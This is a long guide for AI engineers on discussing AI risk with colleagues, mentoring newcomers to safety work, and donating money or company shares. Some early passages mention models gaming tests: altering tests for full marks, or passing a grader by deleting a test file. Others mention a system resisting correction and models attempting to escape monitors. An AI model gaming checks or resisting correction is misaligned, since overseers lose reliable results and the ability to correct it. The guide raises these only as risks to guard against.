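1. Ask for the colleague's own view first. In *Interview with David Duvenaud*, Gates starts with what the researcher works on and how he came to it. Then ask what, if anything, worries them about AI. Someone who expects no great advance in AI needs a different conversation from someone who expects one and thinks it will go well.
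2. Choose a concrete failure close to their work. For a colleague who writes training tasks, this might be a model that altered the tests to get full marks. For one who runs servers, it might be the test machines that everyone wrongly believed were offline. Gates concluded that researchers want problems related to what they already do, and that general philosophical ideas are not enough.
3. Offer one reading, of 30 minutes at most, preferably by someone who builds such systems. Gates often recommends Bowman's essay first. A company's own account of an incident may now work better, because nobody can dismiss it as a thought experiment.
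4. State your uncertainty, including which part of the argument you find weakest. Specialists are uncertain too: the 17 safety experts who gave interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* disagreed about how an AI takeover might happen.
5. Suggest one small step that the colleague can finish within a week and that would be useful even if they are right about the larger question.

Before leaving, ask whether either of you changed your mind about anything. If the answer is no, that is a good place to stop.

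### A worked exchange

Suppose the engineer who added the connection check at her coding-assistant company has lunch with a colleague who writes training graders. She asks what he thinks of the recent incidents. He says that every technology has faults, and that engineers will find and fix these as they always have.

She tries to put her colleague's case as well as he could. AI has improved through many small steps, so each model resembles the one before, and most problems should appear in a weak form first. Researchers can deliberately produce a failure such as reward hacking in a small model and test whether a remedy works. Companies lose customers when their products fail, so they have good reason to do this. Serious researchers hold this view. A special edition of the Alignment Newsletter summarises conversations with four who expected safety to be solved "by default", partly because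 they thought sudden jumps in ability unlikely. One interviewee in AI Impacts' *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* says a similar faith in trial and error is fairly common in machine learning. Her colleague says this is what he meant.

She agrees that it is probably true of most faults. But trial and error works only if someone notices the error and can still undo it. Anthropic took months to notice some of its break-ins. And no earlier test would have fully reproduced the situation of a system capable enough to resist correction, because the earlier models couldn't have resisted.

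He replies that the companies did find the incidents, nobody died and the safeguards are better now, which is how trial and error is supposed to work. It's a good answer, and she says so. They still disagree about whether the first really serious failure will be small enough to recover from. She tells him she doesn't know. She thinks ordinary engineering may well be enough, but she wouldn't want to rely on it when being wrong would do so much harm.

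Neither of them has evidence that would settle the question over lunch, so she stops arguing. She sends him Anthropic's account of the model it trained on faulty environments and asks whether he would spend half an hour trying to cheat on one of his own graders. If he can't, she has learned that his graders are better than she feared. Suppose he finds that a program can pass by deleting a test file. He fixes the grader that afternoon and checks two others. He still thinks she worries too much, but the grader will no longer reward his next model for deleting that file.

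### How it goes wrong

A colleague may feel that someone is recruiting them. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates worries that young advocates treat researchers as a crowd of easily influenced future allies. Established researchers have worked-out views and need time to fit a new idea into them, and Gates thinks their relationship with the person raising it matters separately from the quality of the arguments. An invitation to a reading group, a second article and a suggestion to change jobs, all in the same week, will make the first friendly question look like a tactic. It is better to follow up at most once and keep talking about other things.

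Trying to be persuasive can also become manipulative. One reader of the reading-material test suggested starting with uncontroversial ideas and letting people reach the alarming conclusions later. This frightened another reader, because the technique works equally well for false claims. It is courteous to choose an example the listener understands, but a colleague who discovers that you hid what you believe until they had agreed to something smaller will have good reason to distrust your next warning. An engineer who is worried about extinction can say so in one sentence and then return to the grader.

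Overstated probabilities do similar damage. Someone who announces a 50% chance of catastrophe is likely to be asked how they got the number, and usually has no good answer. Quoting a survey median as if it were a measurement is no better, since the respondents were guessing too. It is better to give the colleague a reason to examine, as in "I think this is unlikely but far too likely to ignore, mainly because nobody knows how to check what these models are aiming for." It also helps to mention an observation that would make you less worried, such as several years in which monitors caught every serious attempt by a model to escape.

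When a manager raises the subject, a junior engineer may agree only because the manager writes her performance review. The manager then doesn't learn her real opinion, and she may resent the work that follows. A manager should put any safety task on the team's ordinary work plan, with time allowed for it, and leave people's beliefs about AI out of it. In a group discussion, the most senior person should speak last. If a manager wants a frank conversation about the larger risks, someone with no say over the engineer's pay is a better person to start it.

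A sceptical professor can end a conversation with a junior researcher at any time. But professors told Gates that graduate students often steer their professors' research. A student will probably get further by bringing one surprising experimental result to a weekly meeting than by defending a general theory of AI risk.

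## Advising and mentoring people who are entering AI safety

A colleague or student who is worried about AI may ask what to do next. Helping them takes some time but no change of job. It is a small part of field-building, which means bringing people, money and status into AI safety rather than doing the research. The help can take four forms.

| Form | Typical time | What the helper does |
|---|---|---|
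| Referral | Up to an hour | Introduces the newcomer to someone, or writes a reference |
| Single advisory call | About an hour, with preparation | Discusses the options and suggests a next step |
| Regular technical mentoring | An hour or two a week for several months | Reviews code, experiments and drafts |
| Joint supervision | 2 to 10 hours a week for about three months | Runs a research project together with a safety specialist |

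### What an outsider can teach

Much of what a new safety researcher has to learn is ordinary machine learning practice. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, tells software engineers that they can already help with tasks such as fixing tests that fail overnight or making experiments run on many processors at once. People who can do these tasks can also teach them. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with experienced ones, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, who said candidates needed more practice with large shared codebases and with coordinating across teams. They also said that junior engineers often accept badly designed AI-written code that a senior engineer would reject. A mentor could probably help by spending an hour reading such code with a junior engineer.

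Skills in experiment design and writing also transfer well to AI safety. A mainstream researcher knows to compare a new method with a simple one, and to repeat a run before believing a small improvement. She also knows the older literature. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports complaints from language researchers that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods. It also cites David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, who found that safety researchers outside universities said they avoided the usual conferences partly because they didn't know how to write machine learning papers.

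Anyone who has hired engineers can help a newcomer practice for an interview or edit their CV. According to MATS's interviewees, most jobs putting safety methods into products at frontier companies go to engineers who already work there. A newcomer who applies only from outside may not know this, and someone who works at one of these companies can tell them.

Mentees most need a safety specialist when choosing the question and judging whether the answer matters. A mentor from computer vision can tell whether a detector works, but may not know that other groups have already tried it on language models, or whether it would catch a model trying to avoid detection. MATS's interviewees called this kind of judgement "research taste", and it was perhaps the hardest skill to develop.

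Joint supervision is a good way for safety specialists to support more newcomers. The specialist helps to pick the research question and checks in once a month, while a mainstream ML researcher meets the newcomer every week. If each check-in takes an hour, a specialist who would otherwise have spent an hour a week with one newcomer can support about four.

### What a referral is worth

Safety organisations rely heavily on references from people they know. MATS's interviewees said the best evidence about a candidate came from having worked with them or from a trusted colleague's strong endorsement. They gave little weight to ordinary academic letters because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

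MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* analyses applications for its summer 2026 fellowship. Of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation, 19.6% made at least one mentor's shortlist, compared with 7.2% of those without one. The gap was much smaller for referees from the AI industry: 10.2% of applicants with one were shortlisted, compared with 8.3% of those without. The first gap surely overstates the effect of the reference itself, since people with a referee from a safety organisation have usually worked in the field already.

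The type of referee also seems to be a poor predictor of who will do well. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* looked at 59 fellows from an earlier round who had both application scores and later ratings from mentors. Once the application scores were known, having a safety referee did not help predict the mentors' ratings. The sample is small, but the result suggests that newcomers without contacts in safety lose places for reasons that have little to do with ability.

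Someone outside AI safety can introduce the newcomer to a safety researcher who needs a small piece of work done, which may lead to a reference that counts for more than the outsider's own. The outsider can also write a reference that is easy to compare with others. A stranger learns more from "She was the second fastest of the 15 interns I have supervised, but she needed help choosing what to test" than from a page of praise.

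### Single calls and the case of Arkose

After the 2022 interviews, Vael Gates founded Arkose, a non-profit that offered calls to experienced machine learning professionals. Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose spoke to 311 of them for an average of 37 minutes. Its staff explained the risks, matched research directions to the person's expertise and suggested specific jobs, grants or courses. They could also introduce people to 41 safety experts. Of the participants, 114 set goals for a later check-in, and only 4% had more than one call.

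Finding these people took a lot of effort. Arkose emailed 200 to 500 researchers a week, and 2.3% responded. Of the 311 participants, 179 came from emails to authors at three leading conferences.

Only 52% of the people Arkose called gave feedback, and they did so straight after the call. Of those, 78% said the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety, which is about 126 people, or 41% of everyone Arkose called. If everyone who didn't respond felt the same way, the share would be 89%, so the true share could be anywhere between 41% and 89%. How people felt is also weak evidence of what they later did, especially because they answered just after a friendly conversation with someone who had given them free advice.

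There was no comparison group either. People who book a call about AI safety with a stranger are already interested, and many would have found the same reading lists and job boards on their own. Arkose gave more detail after its first 161 calls, when 86 people had answered this question. Of these, 61.6% reported gaining up to three months, 13.9% reported gaining three to twelve months, and three people (3.5%) reported a significant change of path. So most respondents thought they would have reached the same point within three months without the call.

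For comparison, 15% of Gates's interviewees reported months later that they had done something new at work. They had not asked for career advice, so Arkose's callers may well have done more. Arkose sent its own form after six months and reported that people had taken various concrete steps, but it gave few specific cases in order to protect participants' privacy.

Arkose closed in 2025 for lack of money. It had asked for $200,000, which together with its remaining funds would have paid for another year and 300 to 800 calls. That is about $250 to $670 a call, excluding the remaining funds. Several funders said it was close to meeting their bar for funding. Most gave little or no explanation for refusing, and Arkose's staff guessed that funders feared a clumsy approach might put senior researchers off AI safety. The weak public evidence may also have counted against it, though funders may have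 seen more than that, because Arkose offered to show interested donors more of its analysis.

Someone who advises people she already knows avoids most of the work of finding them. She can also ask them six months later what they did and what they would have done without her advice.

### How mentoring programmes use outsiders

MATS is the best-documented mentoring programme. Its fellows work full-time for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, with a stipend, housing and computing power. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, each fellow can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor, and MATS research managers meet most fellows and mentors weekly. Fellows may then apply for a funded extension of 6 or 12 months, and about 80% of those who apply get one. Very strong candidates with other duties can sometimes attend half-time.

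Places are scarce. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, of whom 804 reached mentor review and 126 (5.7%) received offers. MATS had about 100 mentors for that round.

The published outcomes for MATS alumni look good. MATS says on its website that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. It had earlier reported that about 80% of alumni were working in AI safety and security, but the two figures cover different groups, so the drop may not reflect a real decline.

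These figures don't show how many would have entered the field anyway. The best evidence on that comes from a 2024 MATS survey, which 46% of alumni (72 people) answered. Of the respondents, 78% said that one of their publications possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without the programme. That share includes people who answered only "possibly", and alumni who had left the field were probably less likely to reply. When surveyed, 49% of respondents had a job or internship in alignment and 29% were doing independent research.

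In a later MATS survey about what had helped them, alumni most often named better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Someone outside AI safety can teach many of those skills but has fewer of the connections.

SPAR, a remote part-time programme, is easier to combine with another job. Mentors choose to give 2 to 10 hours a week for three months, and SPAR says mentees typically work 5 to 20 hours a week. Mentors set the project and pick their mentees, while SPAR's staff advertise the project, handle the administration and can help with screening applicants and computing costs. The spring 2026 round had more than 130 projects.

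SPAR usually wants mentors with the research experience of a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS fellow. Many mainstream researchers have that experience. But the project must concern risks from AI, so a mentor who is new to the subject should share it with a specialist. SPAR says that past participants have published at leading conferences and found jobs in AI safety, but it doesn't say what proportion did.

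### Whether mentors, jobs or money limit the field

The biggest constraint on junior technical researchers seems to be the time of people who can supervise them. MATS's interviewees said that each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore hire people who need little supervision, and many capable juniors can't get into the field.

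The number of newcomers makes this worse. About twice as many people are due to finish research fellowships in 2026 as were counted in the whole field in 2025. Even a fast-growing field couldn't employ them all at once. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of what organisations have published about hiring, says many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and some leave places empty.

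AI safety employers can struggle to fill jobs. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* notes that some posts attract hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what the employer wants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds shortages of senior operations staff, security specialists and research managers, who keep other people's projects on course. A good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, so an experienced leader of an ordinary product team may be closer to qualifying than she thinks.

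A lack of money limits some organisations, as Arkose found. This is partly because too few people are available to assess funding requests. The same review cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide, and that they pass over promising projects because they don't have time to consider them.

The review relies heavily on material from MATS and one large funder, and MATS benefits from the idea that the field needs better-trained people. Still, the review's account fits the numbers. It suggests that outsiders can do the most good by helping experienced engineers move into the field or by taking over routine supervision from specialists, since both ease a real shortage. Encouraging one more student to apply for the same fellowships helps much less.

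### How long a newcomer takes to become useful

Applications for MATS's winter 2027 programme closed on 6 September 2026, and the programme ends on 10 April 2027. A fellow who then does an extension will finish between late 2027 and spring 2028, about 14 to 20 months after applying. Many fellows produce useful research before then, but a student who still has to learn machine learning will take longer.

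By that time the available jobs may have changed. MATS's interviewees expected AI to reduce the demand for junior people who mainly carry out technical tasks within two to five years (late 2027 to late 2030). They expected more demand for people with good judgement who can direct AI systems. These predictions deserve caution, because when a reader asked how well a similar MATS report from 2024 had held up, a member of its team said they had not formally checked.

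A mentor who expects very capable AI within two years should favour people who could start useful work within weeks. If progress is slower, a first-year student might have a 30-year career ahead, and early help could matter a lot. Nobody knows which forecast is right, so a sensible compromise is a first project whose result would be useful even if the newcomer did nothing else. Newcomers would also benefit from practising how to choose experiments and check AI-written work, since those skills are likely to stay valuable longest.

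### Forty hours a year

Suppose an engineer with ten years' experience can give 40 hours a year. She could hold 30 calls, each taking 37 minutes plus 43 minutes of preparation and follow-up, or she could mentor one student. She compares the two options by the extra months of full-time safety work each would produce.

For the calls, she starts with Arkose's early survey. She takes the middle of the first two ranges (1.5 and 7.5 months) and ignores the three changes of path. Respondents then gained about 170 months between them. Spread over all 161 calls, as if the people who didn't answer gained nothing, that comes to 1.05 months a call. She halves this because people are generous straight after a conversation, and assumes that one person in five will ever do full-time safety work:

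30 × 1.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 ≈ 3.2 months

Colleagues would have to refer these 30 people to her, because at Arkose's response rate she would need to email about 1,300 strangers to find them herself.

With the student, she would spend two hours a week for 13 weeks, and 14 more hours on choosing the student, planning the project and writing references. The student would work 130 hours, or about 0.8 months, and she assumes that half of this work wouldn't have happened without her. She also assumes that her help raises the student's chance of getting a safety job and keeping it for two years from 30% to 40%:

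0.4 + 0.1 × 24 = 2.8 months

| Assumption | 30 calls | One student |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Only one caller in ten ever does safety work | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Mentoring adds 20 points to the student's chances | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Half the time, an equally good applicant would have got the student's job | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| The job starts in a year, and only work in the next two years counts | 3.2 | 1.6 |

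The last row assumes that the callers who move do so within the two years. The totals are too close, and the assumptions too rough, to favour either option in general. An engineer who knows many experienced people should probably choose the calls, since a month of an experienced person's work is usually worth more than a month of a student's. An engineer who knows few experienced people, but has found a student nobody else will supervise, should mentor the student.

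She can also combine the two. She could spend eight hours on six calls and end each one by suggesting a small task, such as reproducing one result from a safety paper. She could then offer the remaining 32 hours to whoever does the task well. A finished task is a better reason to spend time on someone than an enthusiastic conversation, which in Gates's interviews was a poor guide to later action.

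### When help does harm

Advisers tend to recommend the route that worked for them, but in this field that route may no longer be open. Someone who got her job through a coding test might tell a newcomer to spend months practising for one. MATS (2026) found across three rounds that scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them. An adviser should say how old her information is and suggest that the newcomer check it with someone hired in the past year.

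Advisers can also mislead people about rejection. In three MATS rounds, application information explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, so selectors turn away many people who would have done well. One rejection is poor evidence that someone is unsuited to the work, and MATS says it regularly accepts people who have applied several times. But advisers shouldn't encourage endless attempts. Before an applicant gives up a job or a doctorate, the adviser and applicant should agree on how many times to apply and what to do if every application fails.

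Even a good programme has drawbacks. In the 2024 survey, one MATS alumnus said leaving for a while to work on an unrelated topic had slightly affected their relationship with their doctoral supervisor. Another thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their machine learning job. A third alumnus came away feeling they had no place in the field. Before praising a programme, a mentor could usefully ask the newcomer what they would give up to join it.

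Newcomers want a famous mentor because the name looks good on a CV, and this can lead to poor matches. MATS alumni got least from mentors who had very little time or little mentoring experience. Fame isn't a bad sign in itself, since some of the most helpful mentors worked at leading companies. A newcomer should ask how many hours a mentor will actually give and talk to someone the mentor has supervised before.

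Mentors, too, may favour people they already know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for his team, told Transformer that choosing someone he already knew was "just so much easier". MATS picks advisers, who pick mentors, who pick fellows, which MATS calls a "chain of trust". This lets a small staff judge research they don't fully understand, but it may also favour people and topics that those at the start of the chain already like. Transformer reports that students' need for advisers drew some academics towards interpretability, a fashionable subject that Dan Hendrycks considers misguided. A mentor from outside the field can partly correct for this by reserving her time for someone without connections.

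A mentor in mainstream machine learning may also steer a newcomer into capabilities work without meaning to. Most of her contacts work on capabilities, her own team may be hiring, and her employer may pay her a bonus for each recruit. In the 2024 survey, only one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) was working on capabilities. MATS later listed three alumni doing this work, two of them on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at Anthropic. The number could be higher, since more than half of the alumni didn't reply to the survey.

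A mentor should tell the newcomer about any referral bonus she would receive and any vacancies on her own team. When they discuss a job at a frontier company, she can suggest that the newcomer ask which project they would work on for the first six months and whether a manager could move them to product work without their consent. If the newcomer wants to take a capabilities job to build skills first, she can ask them to write down which skill they need and the date by which they will leave, and offer to call them on that date.

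## Donating money and shares

People with no time to mentor can donate money to pay for someone else's time. Many safety non-profits pay their staff less than $120,000 a year, so a well-paid engineer could cover a good part of one salary. A donation doesn't cancel any harm done by the job that funds it, so the donor has to weigh that harm separately.

An engineer living on a salary may have a few thousand dollars a year to give, and can give it to almost anyone at any time. A shareholder in an AI company may have hundreds of times as much, but she may not be allowed to sell her shares yet and may owe tax when she does. Her wealth also depends on the industry that her donations are supposed to make safer.

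### Who pays for AI safety

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to the Associated Press, but that total includes money for global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety.

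Advisers to donors roughly estimated in 2025 that total spending on AI safety was hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They estimated that about $100 million went to technical research and about $10 million to efforts to influence US policy.

Several organisations help wealthy people choose where to give. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* lists Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation, the Effective Institutions Project and Coefficient Giving, which seeks donors who give over $250,000 a year. Coefficient Giving has admitted that it provides too large a share of the field's funding and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. It is Transformer's main funder, though Transformer discloses this and quotes several critics of Coefficient Giving.

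### What smaller donors can reach

Grantmakers are short of time, so they tend to neglect grants too small to justify a day's assessment. People entering the field have done useful work on grants of £10,000 or less, and sometimes a few hundred dollars for computing time is enough. An engineer who has worked with an applicant already knows most of what a grantmaker would spend a day finding out.

Some organisations also need money from people without ties to frontier AI companies. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, does not accept personal donations from staff at frontier companies. A machine learning engineer at a bank or hospital can donate to both.

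Large funders may avoid groups that campaign against AI companies, such as PauseAI, which wants to halt frontier AI development. A donor who agrees with such a group may therefore make more difference by supporting it than by giving to a research institute with several rich backers.

A small gift can also achieve less than it seems to. If Coefficient Giving would have covered the last $5,000 of a charity's budget, a donor who covers it instead has in effect given $5,000 to whatever Coefficient Giving funds next. It is worth asking the charity who else would pay and what it would cut if nobody did.

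### Charities, funds and campaigns

In the United States, the type of recipient determines whether a gift is tax-deductible and how the recipient can use it. Donors to a 501(c)(3) charity can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but the charity may do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates for office. A 501(c)(4) advocacy group can lobby without limit and do some election work, but gifts to it aren't deductible.

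A donor-advised fund is an account that takes an irrevocable, tax-deductible gift now and pays it out later on the donor's advice. The organisation running the account legally owns the money and is a 501(c)(3), so it can't pay a political campaign even if the donor advises it to. In practice, the money goes only to charities.

| Recipient | Deductible gift? | Tax on the rise in value of donated shares? | Can it support candidates? |
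|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | Yes | No | No |
| Donor-advised fund | Yes, when the money goes in | No | No |
| 501(c)(4) advocacy group | No | No | Within limits |
| Candidate's campaign | No | Yes | Yes |

One donor put a good part of his wealth into an account that could only give to charities. Within a year he decided that the best opportunities weren't charities, but he couldn't take the money out. Another donor suggested a swap in which he would fund a charity someone else favoured and that person would fund the advocacy group he favoured. Doing this with campaign contributions could break US law, which forbids making a political contribution in another person's name, so it's worth seeing a lawyer first.

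These accounts also have no deadline for distributing the money to charities. A donor gets the whole deduction in the first year even if no charity receives anything for a decade.

### Steps for a salaried engineer

1. Decide how much. Savings come first, so that the engineer could still afford to resign. Giving What We Can, which promotes donations to charities it considers effective, asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, a Swedish report citing the *Financial Times*, counts more than 60 current and former Anthropic employees who have done so. Someone new to giving could start with 2% and raise it if the first year goes well.
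2. Choose the form. Cash is simplest. Before sending any, she should look up her employer's match, which is a promise to add to an employee's gift in a fixed ratio, usually up to a yearly limit. In Britain, the Gift Aid scheme adds 25p to each pound from a taxpayer, so the £2,000 that the medical chatbot engineer can give each year becomes £2,500. An American with investments that have gained value for more than a year can save tax by giving those instead of cash.
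3. Choose the date. Match limits often reset in January, so a gift in December and another in January may both qualify. Otherwise she will usually do best to give in the year she earns the money, for reasons that the timing calculation below makes clear.
4. Choose the recipient. Three hours is enough research for a gift of $2,000. She can ask two or three charities what they would do with the extra money and whether they take funds from companies they assess. If she doesn't have three hours, she can give to a fund whose managers choose for her.
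5. Check the result. She should write down what she expects the gift to achieve and look again after a year. A charity that can't say what it did with the money, or that would plainly have done the same without it, should lose its place to another.

Suppose the engineer who added the connection check at her coding-assistant company earns $180,000 and decides to give 5%, or $9,000. Her employer matches the first $4,000. She first considers a non-profit that tests AI models, but it refuses her employer's match because the company sells AI products. So she gives the matched donation to a mentoring programme and the rest to the testing non-profit, without a match.

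| Recipient | Her gift | Match | Received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentoring programme | $4,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Testing group | $4,000 | 0 | $4,000 |
| A student's computing time | $1,000 | 0 | $1,000 |
| Total | $9,000 | $4,000 | $13,000 |

The engineer can't deduct the $1,000 she gave the student, because the student isn't a charity. A year later, the student's experiment has failed, but she has published why, which is a reasonable return on the money. The mentoring programme did everything it promised, but its director admits that a foundation had already offered to pay for the same places. The engineer therefore moves that part of her gift to a programme that still needs funding.

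### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Trading began on 19 November. KSL reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the sale price.

Other employees have also made pledges, which Anthropic matches in shares. The company gives three shares for each one donated by longer-serving staff and one for each donated by newer staff. The lower rate applies to people whose offer letters came on or after 17 May 2024, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. In its 2022 job adverts, Anthropic offered the higher rate on up to half of an employee's shares, and newer staff reportedly have a lower limit.

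The company makes the match in Class N shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the flotation, describes these as having the same financial rights as ordinary shares but no votes. They generally become ordinary shares when their owner sells them to an unrelated buyer, so a charity loses no money by receiving them instead of ordinary shares.

In the prospectus, Anthropic disclosed that it had reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. TechCrunch used this to estimate the pledges themselves at about $23 billion and the match at about $53 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. The estimate assumes a price of about $95 a share, and it fits the number of reserved shares if 84% of them are for early staff:

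- Early staff: 550 million × 84% = 462 million matching shares. At 3 to 1, employees pledged a third as many, or 154 million.
- Newer staff: 550 million × 16% = 88 million matching shares. At 1 to 1, employees pledged the same number, 88 million.
- Total pledged: 242 million shares × $95 = about $23 billion.

Many charities that advertise a donation match would have received the matching money anyway. Anthropic's match looks more genuine, because the company would presumably keep any shares that nobody claims. In *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg treats the match as a cost to the other owners, whose stakes would shrink by about 3% if the company issued all 550 million shares.

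### Why pledges are not grants

The value of a pledge changes with the share price. Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Slips Below IPO Price In Premarket* reports a first-day high of $115.10 and close of $97.17. *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) reports that on 24 November the shares fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91. At that closing price, the same 242 million pledged shares were worth $19.8 billion, over $3 billion less than TechCrunch's estimate.

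People who promise to donate can also change their minds. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) takes its title from the terms of the founders' promise. Even among employees who intend to keep their word, many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. After that, the shares may sit in donor-advised funds for years.

Anthropic employees donated shares in August 2026, and in October the company matched them with about 28 million of its own. Protos calculated a price of $71.43 a share from the accounts, which makes the match worth about $2 billion.

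Charities have reason to be cautious about relying on promised donations. In 2022, several had made plans around grants from the foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, which then collapsed in a fraud. Some had to return money they had already received. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project, told Transformer that nobody could reclaim gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic shares in the same way. But a charity that hires staff because of a pledge still has to pay them if the money never arrives.

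### Steps for a shareholder

1. Decide how much, as a number of shares. A shareholder who promises a charity "about $400,000" when 4,000 shares trade near $100 may end up delivering $300,000. If her employer offers a match, she should normally use all of it before making any unmatched gift to charity, though never with money she would need in order to quit.
2. Give the shares themselves instead of selling them first. Suppose she has 1,000 shares that cost her $14 each and now trade at $82. If she sells them, she makes a gain of $68,000. A 25% tax takes $17,000 of that, which leaves $65,000 to donate. If she gives them directly after holding them for more than a year, the charity can sell them and keep the full $82,000.
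3. Give as soon as the rules allow, and have the charity or donor-advised fund sell at once. The grants then no longer depend on one company's share price. She should first set aside whatever she might want for political gifts or advocacy groups, since she can't get it back out of the fund.
4. Choose recipients of more than one kind. An adviser can help with large sums, but a donor who leaves everything to Coefficient Giving adds to the concentration that it has asked others to reduce.
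5. Check what charities have actually received. Money that has merely entered a donor-advised fund hasn't yet paid for any work. A written deadline, such as paying out everything within three years, makes delay easier to notice.

Shareholders in private companies have less control over the date. OpenAI has let staff donate shares only during windows that it opens. Press reports described one in late 2025, which some current and former employees had waited years for. An OpenAI employee who wants to give may have little time once the next window opens, so it helps to choose a charity and open an account that accepts private shares beforehand. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, can plan around a known date and a published match.

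### Giving now or waiting

A donor who waits a year may have more money and know more about where to send it, but the money may achieve less by then. To compare these effects, she can work out the return her investments would have to earn for waiting to be worthwhile.

Suppose a donor believes that $1 given to her favourite project now does as much good as $1.70 given in a year. If she is certain to give to that project, waiting does more good only if her investments grow by more than 70% over the year.

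She might, however, find something better during the year. Suppose that having a free choice next year would make $1.40 as useful as $1.70 tied to today's favourite. Then she needs only $1.40 next year to match $1 now, so the required return falls to 40%. In general:

required return = (next year's dollars needed to match $1 now ÷ value of a free dollar next year) − 1

Here, an uncommitted dollar is worth about 1.21 dollars committed to today's favourite (1.70 ÷ 1.40). Both inputs are guesses, and the result depends heavily on the 1.70.

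| Dollars needed next year to match $1 now | Value of a free dollar | Required return |
|---|---|---|
| 1.70 | 1.00 (she learns nothing) | 70% |
| 1.70 | 1.21 | 40% |
| 3.00 | 1.21 | 147% |
| 1.20 | 1.21 | −1% |

An engineer with ordinary savings can't expect to earn 40% in a year. She should give now unless she thinks money will lose little of its usefulness, as in the last row, where even a savings account earns enough to make up for the loss.

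When Anthropic's share price rises, its shareholders have more to donate, but each dollar achieves less. Their shares rose from $25.91 in February 2026 to $83 in November, a gain of 220%, which is higher than every row in the table. Many other likely donors own the same shares, so when the price triples, all of their planned gifts triple too, and charities have far more money for the same few good projects. Rapid gains would also probably mean that AI was advancing quickly, which would leave less time for any donation to help.

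There are other reasons to give early. A non-profit that can hire this year may be able to train next year's recruits. Advocates need time to get to know legislators, and larger donations later can't make up for lost time. Companies that oppose regulation may also gain from a boom and spend more on politics. Many people who postpone giving never start. David Callahan, who edits *Inside Philanthropy*, told Transformer that the very rich tend "toward modest giving or inaction" at first.

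The best argument for waiting is that donors in this field often change their minds, as the man with the donor-advised fund did. Some people also doubt that money donated next year will be worth much less than money donated now. They say the largest funder could already spend several times more if it wanted to, so the real limit is a shortage of people who can find and assess projects, which a stock market flotation won't fix. They add that some expected a surge of donors after a public warning about extinction in 2023, but it never really came.

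If they are right, the first input is close to 1 and little is lost by waiting. But there is a specific reason to expect a change in the spring of 2027, which wasn't true of the earlier forecasts. A salaried engineer who already knows of a good project that is short of money should fill the gap before then. One who doesn't could use a small part of this year's gift to learn more, for example by funding a trial project by someone she might later support on a larger scale.

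### Political gifts

In the 2026 elections, one person could give a candidate for the US Congress up to $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. The limits change every two years, so new ones apply in 2027. Only citizens and permanent residents may contribute, which excludes the many machine learning engineers in the United States on work visas. These gifts aren't tax-deductible.

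The limits on direct gifts to candidates give an ordinary engineer's donation unusual weight, because a billionaire can't give a campaign any more than the engineer can. Rich donors can give unlimited amounts to super PACs, which campaign for or against candidates but may not coordinate with them. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports that AI-related super PACs had spent $25 million on races by the spring of 2026. But a super PAC has to guess what a candidate needs, while a campaign can spend direct gifts on staff or rallies.

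Outside money can also backfire. When Alex Bores, the main author of New York's law on frontier AI, ran for Congress, a super PAC opposed to AI regulation spent millions against him. Other wealthy interests responded by spending millions supporting him, and his opponents then accused him of owing favours to billionaires.

| Gifts to campaigns up to March 2026 | Anthropic staff | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|
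| Number of gifts | 302 | 162 |
| Total | over $880,000 | over $300,000 |

Anthropic employees who donated gave over $12,500 each on average, which suggests there were about 70 of them. Bores received $186,000 from them, and Scott Wiener, who led the effort to pass a similar law in California, received more than $110,000. The three largest donors gave about a third of the Anthropic total. Transformer compiled these figures from official filings, which sometimes list the wrong employer and leave out donors who gave less than $200 in total. Readers can't tell from these figures whether the money changed any result.

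Employees can also give to their company's political committee. Anthropic set up AnthroPAC in April 2026, and it raised about $119,000 from staff in its first weeks. Donors who want to choose the candidates can give to them directly.

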